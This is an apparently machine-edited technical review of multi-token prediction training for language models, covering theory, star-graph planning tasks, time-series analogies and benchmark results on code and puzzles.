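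Unlike Soft-MTP, KL-MTP trains the output layer to make the module agree with the main model. This allows a shortcut in which the output layer reduces the disagreement by discarding the directions in which the module's and main model's states differ. KL-MTP's output layer had a much lower effective rank than Soft-MTP's, but both methods gave the same perplexity. Effective rank shows that MTP reorganizes the output layer, but it poorly predicts how much next-token accuracy the model loses.

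### Learning from the model's own predictions

Soft-MTP is a form of self-distillation, in which one part of a model learns from another part's predictions. Researchers designed most earlier versions to get more drafts accepted. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025), for example, adds a loss that pulls the internal representation behind each early prediction toward the one the model forms once it has the preceding tokens.

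Zhao and colleagues add their distillation loss to the ordinary loss, so the residual remains. To save memory, they compute the distillation loss over only the main model's 10,000 most probable tokens, which account for more than 99% of the probability in their example. The extra loss made drafts more likely to be accepted but had no consistent effect on the main model. In their 2-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 11.3% to 11.7% with one module and fell from 11.1% to 11.0% with four.

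Their experiments also show how distillation can damage next-token prediction. They normally hold the main model's prediction fixed while the module learns to match it. When they let the gradient change both, the main model accepted 94% of drafts instead of 90%, but its next-token loss rose by 0.079 nats and its average accuracy fell from 11.7% to 10.2%. This is likely because training could now reduce the disagreement between the two by making the main model easier to imitate. The rise in loss was more than twice what Teoh measured for standard MTP at 1.2 billion parameters.

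*Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (Kirchenbauer, Hans and colleagues, 2026) uses distillation to train a model that writes several tokens at once without checking them. The model in training, called the student, proposes a run of tokens, and a teacher that starts from the same pretrained model scores each one given the student's earlier proposals. If the student proposed "New Angeles", the teacher would give "Angeles" a low probability after "New". Training with a separate loss on each token of the training text gives no such feedback on whether the proposed tokens fit together, and it worked less well even when the teacher had written the text. The finished model answered GSM8K questions more than three times as fast, with an accuracy drop of less than 5%. That drop includes errors from writing several tokens unchecked, so it doesn't measure the change in next-token prediction.

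### Leaving out unpredictable tokens

If noisy targets do the harm, another remedy is to skip the predictions that are hardest to make. Cui, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AdaMTP*, tried this while fine-tuning models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, several times larger than Teoh's. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the original model over the training text and record the entropy of its next-token prediction at each position.
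2. Start a new group of tokens wherever the entropy jumps by more than a threshold. Within a group, such as a common phrase, entropy tends to fall as the phrase nears its end.
3. Choose the threshold so that the average group is as long as the training horizon.
4. Train each token to predict only the rest of its own group. The last token in a group predicts the next group instead.

The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following.

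| Model | Before fine-tuning | NTP | MTP | AdaMTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 34.4 | 36.3 | 35.9 | 36.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 65.0 | 62.9 | 61.6 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 34.4 | 45.7 | 45.0 | 46.1 |

With a fixed horizon, MTP scored below NTP on all three models. Leaving out predictions across the entropy jumps raised MTP's average slightly above NTP's. This is consistent with noisy targets interfering with the trunk. But skipping predictions also reduces the total weight of the extra losses, so a lower λ might have had some of the same effect.

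The results behind the averages are also mixed. The AdaMTP version of Gemma did better than the NTP version on mathematics but worse on all four programming tests, and every fine-tuned version of Qwen had a lower average than the original. Cui and colleagues measured test scores, not next-token loss, so their results support the noise explanation only indirectly.

### Is information loss the cause?

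Jiang and colleagues describe an "information loss" in MTP, but it can't explain the rise in next-token loss. They divide a reference answer $T$ to a prompt $X$ into blocks $T_1, T_2, \dots$ and compare the uncertainty about the blocks taken separately with the uncertainty about the whole answer. The model writes without seeing the reference, so once the prompt is known, its output provides no further information about which reference answer was drawn. The model therefore drops out of the calculation, and the gap is

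$$\Delta = \sum_m H(T_m\mid X) - H(T\mid X)$$

As Jiang and colleagues note, this gap depends on the data and how it is divided into blocks, not on the model's parameters. It is therefore the same whether a model is trained with MTP or NTP. Larger blocks can only reduce it. In the two-city example, the gap is one bit with blocks of one token and zero with a single block of two. If this gap were the problem, generating one token at a time would give the worst results.

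Their fine-tuning experiments don't show a loss of quality from MTP either. For five models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, MTP raised the average score on two mathematics and four language-understanding tests by 0.9 to 5.9 points compared with NTP. These scores don't measure next-token prediction alone, because the check accepted any drafted token among the main model's top five choices.

Dual-MTP addresses errors that build up when a model continues from its own output. It trains the heads on each text twice, once with the full context and once with random tokens hidden. This raised the average score further on four of the five models. However, with the full context visible, its training loss was slightly higher than standard MTP's for every head, so the better scores did not come from predicting the training text more accurately.

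## Why might looking ahead improve generated text?

When a developer discards the extra heads before generating text, any improvement has to come from how the extra losses changed the trunk. Researchers give three main reasons to expect an improvement. A model trained only to predict the next token can learn a shortcut that fails when it generates text. A model too simple for its data may predict further ahead more accurately if it gives up a little one-step accuracy. And the extra losses may put more weight on the tokens that matter most to the rest of the text.

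### A shortcut that works only in training

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses a path-finding task to show how teacher forcing can fail. The task is set on star graphs, which Ahn and colleagues later adopted, where several paths lead out from a central node. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order, followed by the central node and a goal at the end of one of the paths. The model has to write the path from the central node to the goal.

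Suppose the two paths are 5 → 3 → 8 → 6 and 5 → 1 → 9 → 2, and the goal is 6. The correct answer is "5 3 8 6", and next-token training on it goes as follows:

1. To predict "8", the model reads the correct "5 3" first. It only has to find the edge that starts at 3 and copy the other end. The same lookup predicts "6" after "8".
2. To predict "3", the model has read only "5", which has two outgoing edges. It has to work out which path leads to 6, most simply by tracing back from 6 to 8 to 3.
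3. The model soon learns the lookup, which fits every node after "3". From then on, those nodes teach it nothing about tracing back.
4. Only the "3" still rewards tracing back, and only when every step of the trace is right. A partly correct method does no better than guessing, so training has no gradual route to the full one.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its trainer. When the model generates a path on its own, it isn't given the correct "3", so it picks a path at random and follows it to the end.

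The table shows how often GPT-2 Large, a pretrained transformer, wrote the whole path correctly after training on 200,000 examples of each type of graph.

| Graph | Next-token training | Teacherless training | Next-token training on reversed paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
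| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Next-token training did about as well as choosing a path at random. To check that the model had learned the lookup, the researchers gave it a random first step and let it continue. On every graph except the one with 20 paths, it followed that path to its end more than 99% of the time, whether or not the path led to the goal.

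The task is easy if the model writes the answer in reverse, from the goal to the center. Each node then has only one possible successor, so the lookup is the right method. GPT-2 Large can therefore represent and learn the solution, but it doesn't learn it from ordinary training on the forward path.

Teacherless training replaces the answer in the model's input with copies of a dummy token, so the model has to predict the whole path from the prompt alone. It is an extreme form of MTP, with a horizon as long as the answer and no ordinary next-token loss on the path. It removes the shortcut but makes the task much harder to fit. A smaller GPT model trained from scratch this way solved only the simplest graph, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer, solved none. Where the method worked, accuracy rose first on the nodes nearest the goal, which is consistent with the model learning to trace the path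 back from the goal.

In the path-finding task, nearly all the errors come at the first step. When the researchers supplied the correct first step, accuracy stayed high even on paths with 40 nodes. This differs from the better-known concern that small errors build up during generation. For example, a model with a 1% chance of error at each token has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens.

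Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step, with no later nodes to look up, and it still did no better than chance. The first step is therefore hard to learn without help. The shortcut hurts learning by removing the help that the later nodes could have given, not by distracting the model from a solution it would otherwise find.

### Can next-token training solve the task after all?

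*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) showed that small decoders can learn the task with ordinary next-token training if the examples change slightly. One change is picking the goal at random from anywhere on the path instead of always using the end. Some problems then need only one backward step and others need more, so the model can gradually learn to trace back. The lookup still works with this change, so blocking it can't be essential. Training on paths of different lengths also worked, as did hiding some of the correct nodes in the answer.

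Frydenlund concludes that the original task lacks easier versions of the same search. Frydenlund's earlier paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, reported that teacher forcing could succeed in some alternative settings. These results undercut the claim that next-token training can't teach planning. They also suggest that MTP helps by supplying easier versions of the search, such as predicting "6" directly from "5 3", which requires following two edges.

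None of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the graphs grew. They also depended on details of the setup. With Bachmann and Nagarajan's original settings, including a fixed set of training graphs, the random-goal method succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs.

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested parallel heads instead of teacherless training, and used only the next-token head to generate answers. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, their 16-million-parameter model stayed at 50% accuracy with next-token prediction, however many training examples they gave it. With $n = 2$, it reached 100% after training on 500,000 examples. Ahn and colleagues also found that parallel heads solved graphs of this size, but not the larger ones they tried.

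Huang and colleagues then replaced the star with a binary tree, which branches at every step, so looking up the next edge no longer gives the answer. NTP now improved with more data and larger models. MTP still did better in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited, so it must do more than block the shortcut.

They argue that the extra loss lets a model learn the search one part at a time, and they prove this for a simplified two-layer transformer and a star graph with two paths of three nodes. The middle node is the hard token to predict. With $n = 2$, the extra target is the goal, which the model can copy from the prompt.

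1. In trained versions of this small model, the extra head relied on the first layer's output, so the proof has it read only from there. Its loss teaches the first layer to attend to the goal, regardless of what the second layer has learned.
2. Once the first layer supplies the goal, the second layer can learn to find the node whose edge points to it. That node is the correct next token.

With next-token prediction, the first layer gets its gradient through the second. Attending to the goal lowers the loss only if the second layer can already use it, and the second layer can't learn to use the goal until the first layer supplies it. The proof covers only this small case, but Huang and colleagues saw the same attention pattern in a standard eight-layer transformer trained on five paths of five nodes.

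### From puzzles to text

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to tasks with many correct answers. In one, the model learns a network of parents and children during training, then has to write two children followed by the parent they share. Choosing the parent first is easiest, even though the model writes it last. The researchers compare this to a pun, whose author has to think of the punchline before writing the setup.

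Each model's score was the share of its answers that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. On four tasks, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters scored higher with teacherless fine-tuning than with next-token prediction (NTP), and copied fewer answers from its training data. NTP partly learned these tasks, whereas it failed completely on star graphs. The gap also appeared when the model had to look only two tokens ahead. Some of the tasks have no convenient order, so reversing the answer would not help. However, teacherless training removes the correct earlier tokens from the input, while ordinary multi-token prediction keeps them and adds prediction heads, so the two may not have the same effect.

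A writer sometimes has to choose a later word before an earlier one. Gloeckle and colleagues give the example of a German sentence by Hölderlin that contains the words "meiner durstenden Seele genügen" (roughly, "be enough for my thirsty soul"). The form of "meiner" ("my") depends on the gender of "Seele" ("soul") and on the verb "genügen" ("be enough"), both of which come later. A loss covering the next four tokens would reward a model for predicting these later words at the same time as "meiner".

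A plot twist needs preparation over hundreds or thousands of tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that next-token training may lead models to write arbitrary twists and then force a resolution. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether ordinary text generation suffers from the failure. A four-token horizon would be too short to fix such a problem directly.

Looking ahead can also teach a model false connections. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a very simple linear model on two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. One matrix predicts the next place, and a second matrix uses that prediction to predict the place after it. Because C and D both lead to E, the model can shift some of its prediction after A from C to D and still predict E almost as well. Training with the two-step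 loss strengthened the link from A to D, which never appears in the data.

Multi-token prediction (MTP) can help a model build a map by encouraging it to group histories by where they lead, as long as it doesn't also learn connections that don't exist. When Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to find routes through random networks, MTP made hidden states more alike if they led to the same place two steps later, even when the next steps differed. With $n = 2$, the similarity of these pairs was 0.21 higher than that of random pairs, compared with 0.03 for next-token prediction (NTP). In Teoh and colleagues' experiment on Manhattan routes, models trained with MTP produced more valid routes after random detours than those trained with NTP, so the false connections don't always outweigh the benefit.

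### When the model is too simple for its data

Forecasters have long known that the best model for one step ahead isn't always the best for two. Consider a series of numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Its correlation with itself is 0.714 one step apart and 0.657 two steps apart. We fit a model with a single coefficient, $a$, which predicts the next value as $a x_t$. Rolling the model forward means feeding that prediction back in, so its forecast for two steps ahead is $a^2 x_t$. The average squared errors are

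$$E_1 = 1 - 2(0.714)a + a^2, \qquad E_2 = 1 - 2(0.657)a^2 + a^4$$

The one-step error is lowest at $a = 0.714$. Applying that coefficient twice to forecast two steps ahead gives $0.714^2 \approx 0.51$, but the correlation two steps apart is 0.657, so the forecast fades too quickly. A larger $a$ partly corrects this.

| Model | One-step error | Two-step error |
|---|---|---|
| One coefficient, $a = 0.714$ | 0.490 | 0.590 |
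| One coefficient, $a = 0.77$ | 0.493 | 0.572 |
| Separate coefficients, 0.714 for one step and 0.657 for two | 0.490 | 0.568 |
| Correct model, using the last two values | 0.446 | 0.557 |

Moving $a$ to 0.77 raises the one-step error by 0.003 and lowers the two-step error by 0.018. Training on both errors would give about this value if the two-step error had a weight (λ) of roughly 0.6.

The trade-off exists only because the model is misspecified, meaning that no value of its coefficient can match the process that produced the data. These correlations fit a series in which each value is 0.5 times the previous value plus 0.3 times the one before that, plus noise. A model that uses both earlier values predicts better both one and two steps ahead, with no trade-off between them.

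Published theory draws the same distinction. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, studied linear systems and compared three methods:

- training a model on one-step error and rolling it forward
- training the same kind of model on the errors of its rolled-forward forecasts
- training a separate predictor for each step

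When the model can describe the system correctly and there is plenty of data, applying a one-step predictor repeatedly gives the lowest error. Using a separate predictor for each horizon means estimating more parameters, and the error from limited data grows faster with the horizon. But separate predictors can be much more accurate when the model is given only part of the system's state and is wrongly built as if that part were enough, because they don't build a long forecast out of a flawed short one.

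Research on time series also suggests that training a model to predict several steps ahead can help when the model is misspecified. *Forecasting unstable processes* considers it reasonable to expect that applying a one-step model repeatedly will forecast well if the model is correct, and that fitting the model to the multi-step error will do well if it isn't. *Negative Moment Bounds for Sample Autocovariance Matrices of Stationary Processes* (2023) uses a separate predictor for the chosen number of steps ahead because this is more robust to misspecification.

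The argument is weaker for MTP, which combines parts of these methods. Its heads resemble separate predictors, but ordinary generation uses only the next-token head, applying it repeatedly. In the example, adding a separate coefficient for two steps would leave $a$ at 0.714. The new coefficient would forecast two steps ahead with an error of 0.568, but applying $a$ twice would still give an error of 0.590. The extra loss can improve the repeated one-step forecast only by changing something the two predictions share, which in a language model means the trunk and usually the output layer.

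It is also unclear how badly misspecified a large language model is. The simple model in the example fails because it uses only the latest value, while a transformer can attend to everything in its context. But a transformer still has limited capacity, especially if it is small, so it may make similar compromises. We can't infer the size of those compromises from squared errors on a series of numbers.

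### Do the extra losses emphasize important tokens?

Gloeckle and colleagues observe that some tokens affect the following text more than others. After "She flew to", the choice between "New" and "Los" largely settles the next word, whereas choosing "big" over "large" barely affects what comes next. They call tokens like "New" choice points and argue that multi-token prediction automatically gives them more weight.

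With $n = 2$, three predictions depend on the choice of city. The model has to predict "New" from "She flew", "New" again from "She flew to", and "York" from "She flew to". A token with no consequences appears in only two predictions, one for each offset. In general, $k$ of the predictions at offset $k$ reach across the choice, so the total is

$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

compared with $n$ for a token that affects nothing. With $n = 4$, the choice point gets 10 loss terms and the other token gets 4.

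Discounting more distant predictions shrinks this advantage, because the predictions that reach furthest across the choice get the lowest weights. With $n = 3$, a choice point gets twice the weight of an inconsequential token if all offsets count equally, but only about 1.6 times the weight under harmonic decay or under geometric decay with γ = 0.5. DeepSeek-V3's design lacks this advantage, so any benefits it has must come from something else. Its module already has "New" as input when it predicts "York", so the choice of city makes only the predictions of "New" harder.

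The count also includes terms from heads that the developer will discard. Of the ten terms for $n = 4$, only one trains the next-token head to choose between "New" and "Los", exactly as in ordinary training. The other nine can affect that choice only through shared parameters, perhaps by training the trunk to compute information that is useful for it.

Adding loss terms does not always make the gradient more useful. Once a head predicts "York" from "She flew to" as well as possible, the remaining gradient is noise, which Teoh's Soft-MTP tries to reduce. When Cui and colleagues dropped many of the predictions that reached across hard-to-predict tokens, their average scores went up. If the benefit of multi-token prediction came mainly from those predictions, dropping them should have lowered the scores.

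The count is also a crude measure of importance. The first token of a character's name determines the second, so the name gets extra weight even if any other name would have worked as well. A decision that affects a program 50 lines later gets no extra weight unless it also changes the next few tokens. Gloeckle and colleagues define a choice point by how much it changes the value of the final result, but the training loss doesn't measure that value.

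### The mutual-information argument

Gloeckle and colleagues support the same idea with information theory. Let $X$ be the next token and $Y$ the one after it, both given the text so far. The smallest possible next-token loss is the entropy of $X$, which splits into two parts:

$$H(X) = H(X\mid Y) + I(X;Y)$$

Here $H(X\mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that would remain if $Y$ were known, such as a choice between synonyms. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the part of $X$ that affects $Y$. Adding the second prediction gives

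$$H(X) + H(Y) = 2I(X;Y) + H(X\mid Y) + H(Y\mid X)$$

They drop the last term because it appears again when the model predicts the next token at the following position. The remaining terms count the mutual information twice and the inconsequential part once.

In the two-city example, the mutual information is 1 bit and both conditional entropies are zero, so the sum is 2 bits. If the choice were between "big" and "large", with "house" following either word, the mutual information would be zero and the sum only 1 bit.

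These entropies are properties of the text, so training can't reduce them. The argument needs a version that involves the model's own predictions, and Gloeckle and colleagues derive one in an appendix. With $p$ for the true distribution and $q$ for the model's, they replace the mutual information with

$$I_{p\|q}(X;Y) = D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_X q_Y) - D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term measures the mismatch when we multiply the model's predictions of $X$ and $Y$ as if they were independent. The second uses a joint prediction, $q(x,y)$. Parallel heads supply $q_X$ and $q_Y$ but not $q(x,y)$, so we have to decide where to get it.

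If we multiply the two heads' probabilities to get the joint prediction, the two KL terms are the same and the new quantity is always zero, so doubling it has no effect. If we get the joint prediction by running the model twice with the next-token head, that prediction may not match the second head's. Suppose the next-token head gives "New" 50% and then "York" 100%, while the second head gives "York" 60%. Dividing the joint probability of "New York" by the second head's probability gives 0.5/0.6, or 83%, for "New" given "York". The only alternative, "Los", gets 0%, so the probabilities add up to 83% instead of 100%. The two sides of the formula are still equal, but its conditional terms no longer describe actual predictions.

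The identity works as intended when the heads agree with the joint prediction, as they would in an ideal model. It is less informative about training, when the heads are still learning, and it does not show how the second head's gradient changes the trunk. Gloeckle and colleagues present both arguments as speculation about why MTP helps. Controlled tasks provide a more direct test.

### Repeating a name

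In one task, Gloeckle and colleagues tested induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned a character whose name is two tokens long, a model given the first token again should predict the second. They trained models with 1 million to 1 billion parameters (not counting embeddings) on children's stories, then replaced the names in 100 test stories with random two-token names.

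At 30 million parameters and below, models trained to predict two tokens ($n = 2$) were much better at this than models trained with next-token prediction. The advantage was gone by 100 million parameters, and multi-token prediction was slightly harmful in larger models. Each result comes from two runs, and the researchers used test scores to choose the best checkpoint.

The researchers think the extra loss helps a small model learn to carry information from one part of the text to another. Once the model has learned this, predicting the second half of a name is an ordinary next-token task, and MTP gives no further benefit. A second experiment fits this explanation, because better data had much the same effect as the extra loss. When the training data was nine parts books to one part children's stories, NTP models learned induction earlier and better, and MTP kept its advantage only at the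 two smallest sizes.

This pattern doesn't explain their coding results, where larger models gained most. They suggest that larger models may still benefit on more complicated patterns, but the induction test can't show that.

### Polynomial arithmetic

In a harder task, models must add, multiply, negate or compose polynomials. The coefficients are whole numbers from 0 to 6, with arithmetic that wraps around at 7, and terms of degree five or higher are dropped. Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with 30 million and 100 million parameters on problems with one to five operations, then tested them on problems of those lengths and longer.

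Multi-token prediction (MTP) improved accuracy at every level of difficulty, and by a larger margin than tripling the model's size did. It also helped on problems longer than any in training, although accuracy there remained low. On induction, the benefit was gone at 100 million parameters, so the size at which MTP stops helping seems to depend on how hard the task is.

The researchers also used this task to test their own explanation, that MTP might teach a model to start work on hard tokens early, at positions where the next token is easy. To give the models more opportunity to do this, they put five or ten meaningless "pause" tokens between each question and its answer. If the explanation were right, the pauses should have helped MTP models more than NTP models, but the gap between the two stayed about the same. This result doesn't support the explanation, though it doesn't rule it out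 either.

### Countdown and logic puzzles

Countdown is a number puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. With 3, 4, 5 and 6 and a target of 94, one solution is 5 × 6 = 30, 30 × 3 = 90, 90 + 4 = 94. Starting with 6 − 5 = 1 is correct arithmetic but a dead end, because 1, 3 and 4 can't make 94. The first equation can therefore determine whether the target is still reachable, and its consequences appear within a few tokens.

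*LightMTP* compared the same three MTP designs as in its next-token accuracy tests. The table shows how often each model solved puzzles with targets it hadn't seen in training, averaged over three runs. The study uses $k$ for the horizon.

| Training | $k = 4$ | $k = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel heads with a transformer layer each | 51.4 ± 3.1% | 58.1 ± 0.5% |
| Linear heads | 55.8 ± 0.9% | 58.9 ± 1.2% |
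| DeepSeek-style modules | 55.4 ± 0.4% | 55.1 ± 0.3% |

NTP solved 46.4 ± 1.4%, and every MTP design solved 5 to 12.5 percentage points more. Most of these differences are much larger than the variation between runs. Both kinds of parallel head improved with the longer horizon, but the DeepSeek-style modules didn't, possibly because they receive the correct intermediate tokens, so predicting further ahead puts less pressure on the trunk to plan.

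The researchers also checked whether the target was still reachable after each equation the models wrote. The MTP models kept it reachable more often than the NTP model, starting with the first equation. This is better evidence of planning than the final scores, which could also rise if the models made fewer arithmetic errors.

Huang and colleagues also tested Countdown, along with 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which each variable must be set to true or false so that a list of conditions, each involving three variables, is satisfied. An early value can make a later condition impossible to satisfy, so the model has to take the whole puzzle into account before writing its first token. They used parallel heads and generated with only the next-token head.

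| Horizon | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (NTP) | 60.3% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 63.1% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| 6 | 63.2% | 82.0% |
| 7 | 64.9% | 87.5% |

The gain on Countdown was at most 4.7 points, and predicting one extra token made almost no difference. On 3-SAT, accuracy rose more than eightfold. Neither experiment used the extra heads to generate answers, so the extra losses must have improved the shared trunk or output layer. This answers part of the objection to the choice-point argument, because training heads that are later discarded can improve the head that remains.

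However, 3-SAT puzzles are unusually favorable to multi-token prediction, because almost every token in an answer constrains the others, and a horizon of seven or eight tokens covers a good part of a short solution. In ordinary prose, many of the next seven tokens depend on grammar and common phrases, which a model can often handle one token at a time.

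## When does it improve code, mathematics and summaries?

Puzzles such as 3-SAT suit multi-token prediction (MTP) unusually well, so programs, mathematics and summaries are a better test of its practical value. Gloeckle and colleagues ran the original experiments, with models of up to 13 billion parameters. Their larger MTP models wrote working programs more often than next-token prediction (NTP) models did, but their smallest MTP models did so less often. The benefits for summaries and mathematics were small, and shrank or disappeared with more training data.

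### Scoring programs and summaries

Researchers usually score generated programs with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem passes its tests. Generating exactly $k$ programs would give a noisy estimate, so they generate a larger number $s$, count the $c$ programs that pass, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{s-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{s}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ programs drawn at random from the $s$ all fail. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

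If 20 of 200 programs for a problem pass, that problem scores 10% on pass@1, 66% on pass@10 and almost 100% on pass@100. So pass@1 measures how reliably a model succeeds, while pass@100 depends more on whether its attempts vary enough to include a correct one.

The scores also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random sampling is. In their main comparisons, Gloeckle and colleagues used whichever temperature gave each model its best test score. This raises all the scores somewhat, but the method was the same for NTP and MTP models.

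For summaries, they used ROUGE, which measures how much a generated summary overlaps with a reference summary. ROUGE-2, for example, counts shared pairs of neighboring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both summaries in the same order, with or without other words in between. Precision is that series' share of the generated summary, recall is its share of the reference, and the usual score combines them:

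$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the reference is "She flew to New York yesterday" and the model writes "She flew to York", all four of the model's words match in order, so precision is 4/4, recall is 4/6 and ROUGE-L is 80%. "She flew to New Orleans yesterday" scores 83%, although it names the wrong city. A higher ROUGE score therefore shows that a model's summaries are closer to the references, but not that they are more accurate.

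### Code and model size

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes on code, with and without MTP. The MTP models used parallel heads and had the same total number of parameters as the models without MTP. They tested the models on HumanEval and on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

| Parameters | MBPP, NTP | MBPP, $n=2$ | MBPP, $n=4$ | HumanEval, NTP | HumanEval, $n=2$ | HumanEval, $n=4$ |
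|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 billion | 4.7 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| 3 billion | 11.1 | 11.8 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9 | 24.7 | 26.0 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| 13 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 15.8 |

With $n = 4$, the smallest model's MBPP score fell from 1.8% to 1.0%, while the largest model's rose from 26.0% to 30.5%. Gloeckle and colleagues report that the 13-billion-parameter model solved 17% more problems on MBPP and 12% more on HumanEval. These relative gains equal 4.5 and 1.7 percentage points, and 1.7 points on HumanEval is fewer than three of its 164 problems. The HumanEval gain is larger when the model gets 100 attempts per problem, where pass@100 rose from 56.0% to 63.5%.

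The two larger models also trained on more text than the four smaller ones, 210 billion tokens compared with 91 billion. Within each group, the effect of $n = 4$ on MBPP still rises with model size, from −0.8 to +1.6 points across the smaller models and from +2.1 to +4.5 between the larger ones. But within each group, a larger model also has less training text per parameter.

The models with 3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters both had about 30 training tokens per parameter, so comparing them partly separates the effect of size from that of data. With $n = 4$ instead of NTP, the smaller model gained 14% on MBPP and 0% on HumanEval, while the larger gained 9% and 8%. This comparison doesn't clearly show that size matters on its own.

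The heads also took up a larger share of the layers in the smallest models. With $n = 4$, the next-token prediction passes through 15 layers instead of 18 in the smallest model, and 37 instead of 40 in the largest. Part of the harm at small sizes may therefore come from the shallower network rather than the extra training losses.

Gloeckle and colleagues computed their error bars by resampling the test problems, so the bars leave out differences between training runs. Absolute scores also vary between their experiments, so scores are comparable only within one experiment. For example, a next-token prediction model with about 7 billion parameters and 210 billion training tokens scores 23.9% on MBPP in the comparison of sizes, but 30.0% in the comparison of horizons below. Different sampling settings may explain this gap.

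### How far ahead should a code model predict?

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on about 200 billion tokens of code to find the best number of future tokens to predict. They added a third benchmark, the introductory problems from APPS, on which their models scored much lower.

| Horizon | MBPP, pass@1 | HumanEval, pass@1 | HumanEval, pass@100 | APPS, pass@1 | APPS, pass@100 |
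|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (NTP) | 30.0 | 22.8 | 62.0 | 2.8 | 17.4 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 22.2 | 62.6 | 2.1 | 21.7 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 24.0 | 66.1 | 1.6 | 19.9 |
| 6 | 31.9 | 20.6 | 63.9 | 3.5 | 22.7 |
| 8 | 30.7 | 20.0 | 59.6 | 3.5 | 22.1 |

A horizon of four is best on MBPP and HumanEval, and a horizon of six is best overall on APPS. Gloeckle and colleagues conclude that the best horizon probably depends on the data. All the losses have equal weight, so a longer horizon reduces the next token's share of the total weight, from 1/4 at $n = 4$ to 1/8 at $n = 8$. The decline at $n = 8$ could come from this lower weight as well as from the harder predictions.

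The improvement in HumanEval pass@1 is fragile, since only $n = 4$ beats NTP, and only with one design. With four predicted tokens, linear heads scored 21.9%, the causal and anticausal variants 20.9% each, and parallel heads on a full-depth trunk 22.4%, all below the 22.8% for NTP. These four-token models all beat NTP on MBPP and on HumanEval pass@100, scoring 63.7% to 67.3% on the latter. MTP seems to help more in finding at least one working program among many than in solving HumanEval problems on the first attempt.

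The largest gains came from 7-billion-parameter models that read single bytes and were trained on 314 billion bytes of code.

| Horizon in bytes | MBPP, pass@1 | HumanEval, pass@1 | APPS, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3 | 18.1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 32.3 | 21.8 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 28.6 | 20.4 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 23.0 | 17.2 | 0.6 |

Predicting eight bytes raised the MBPP score by two thirds. A token in this code averages about 2.7 bytes, so eight bytes are about three tokens, and the best horizons for bytes and tokens cover similar amounts of text. Aynetdinov and Akbik's byte models fit this pattern, since predicting four bytes reduced next-token accuracy much less than predicting four tokens did.

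Much of the gain from predicting several bytes makes up for a weak baseline. Predicting the next byte often only requires finishing a word, and the model trained to predict one byte did far worse than the ordinary token model. The model trained to predict eight bytes came close to the token model after training on 1.7 times less data. It scored 32.3% on MBPP and 21.8% on HumanEval, compared with 30.0% and 22.8% for the token model.

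### What happens with more training data?

Gloeckle and colleagues repeated the comparison of NTP and $n = 4$ with 1 trillion tokens, or four passes over their code. The table shows the change from NTP to MTP in percentage points.

| Test | 200 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP, pass@1 | +3.8 | +2.4 |
| MBPP, pass@10 | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| MBPP, pass@100 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| HumanEval, pass@1 | +1.2 | −0.1 |
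| HumanEval, pass@10 | +3.7 | −0.3 |
| HumanEval, pass@100 | +4.1 | +3.2 |
| APPS, pass@1 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| APPS, pass@10 | −0.7 | −2.2 |
| APPS, pass@100 | +2.5 | −0.4 |

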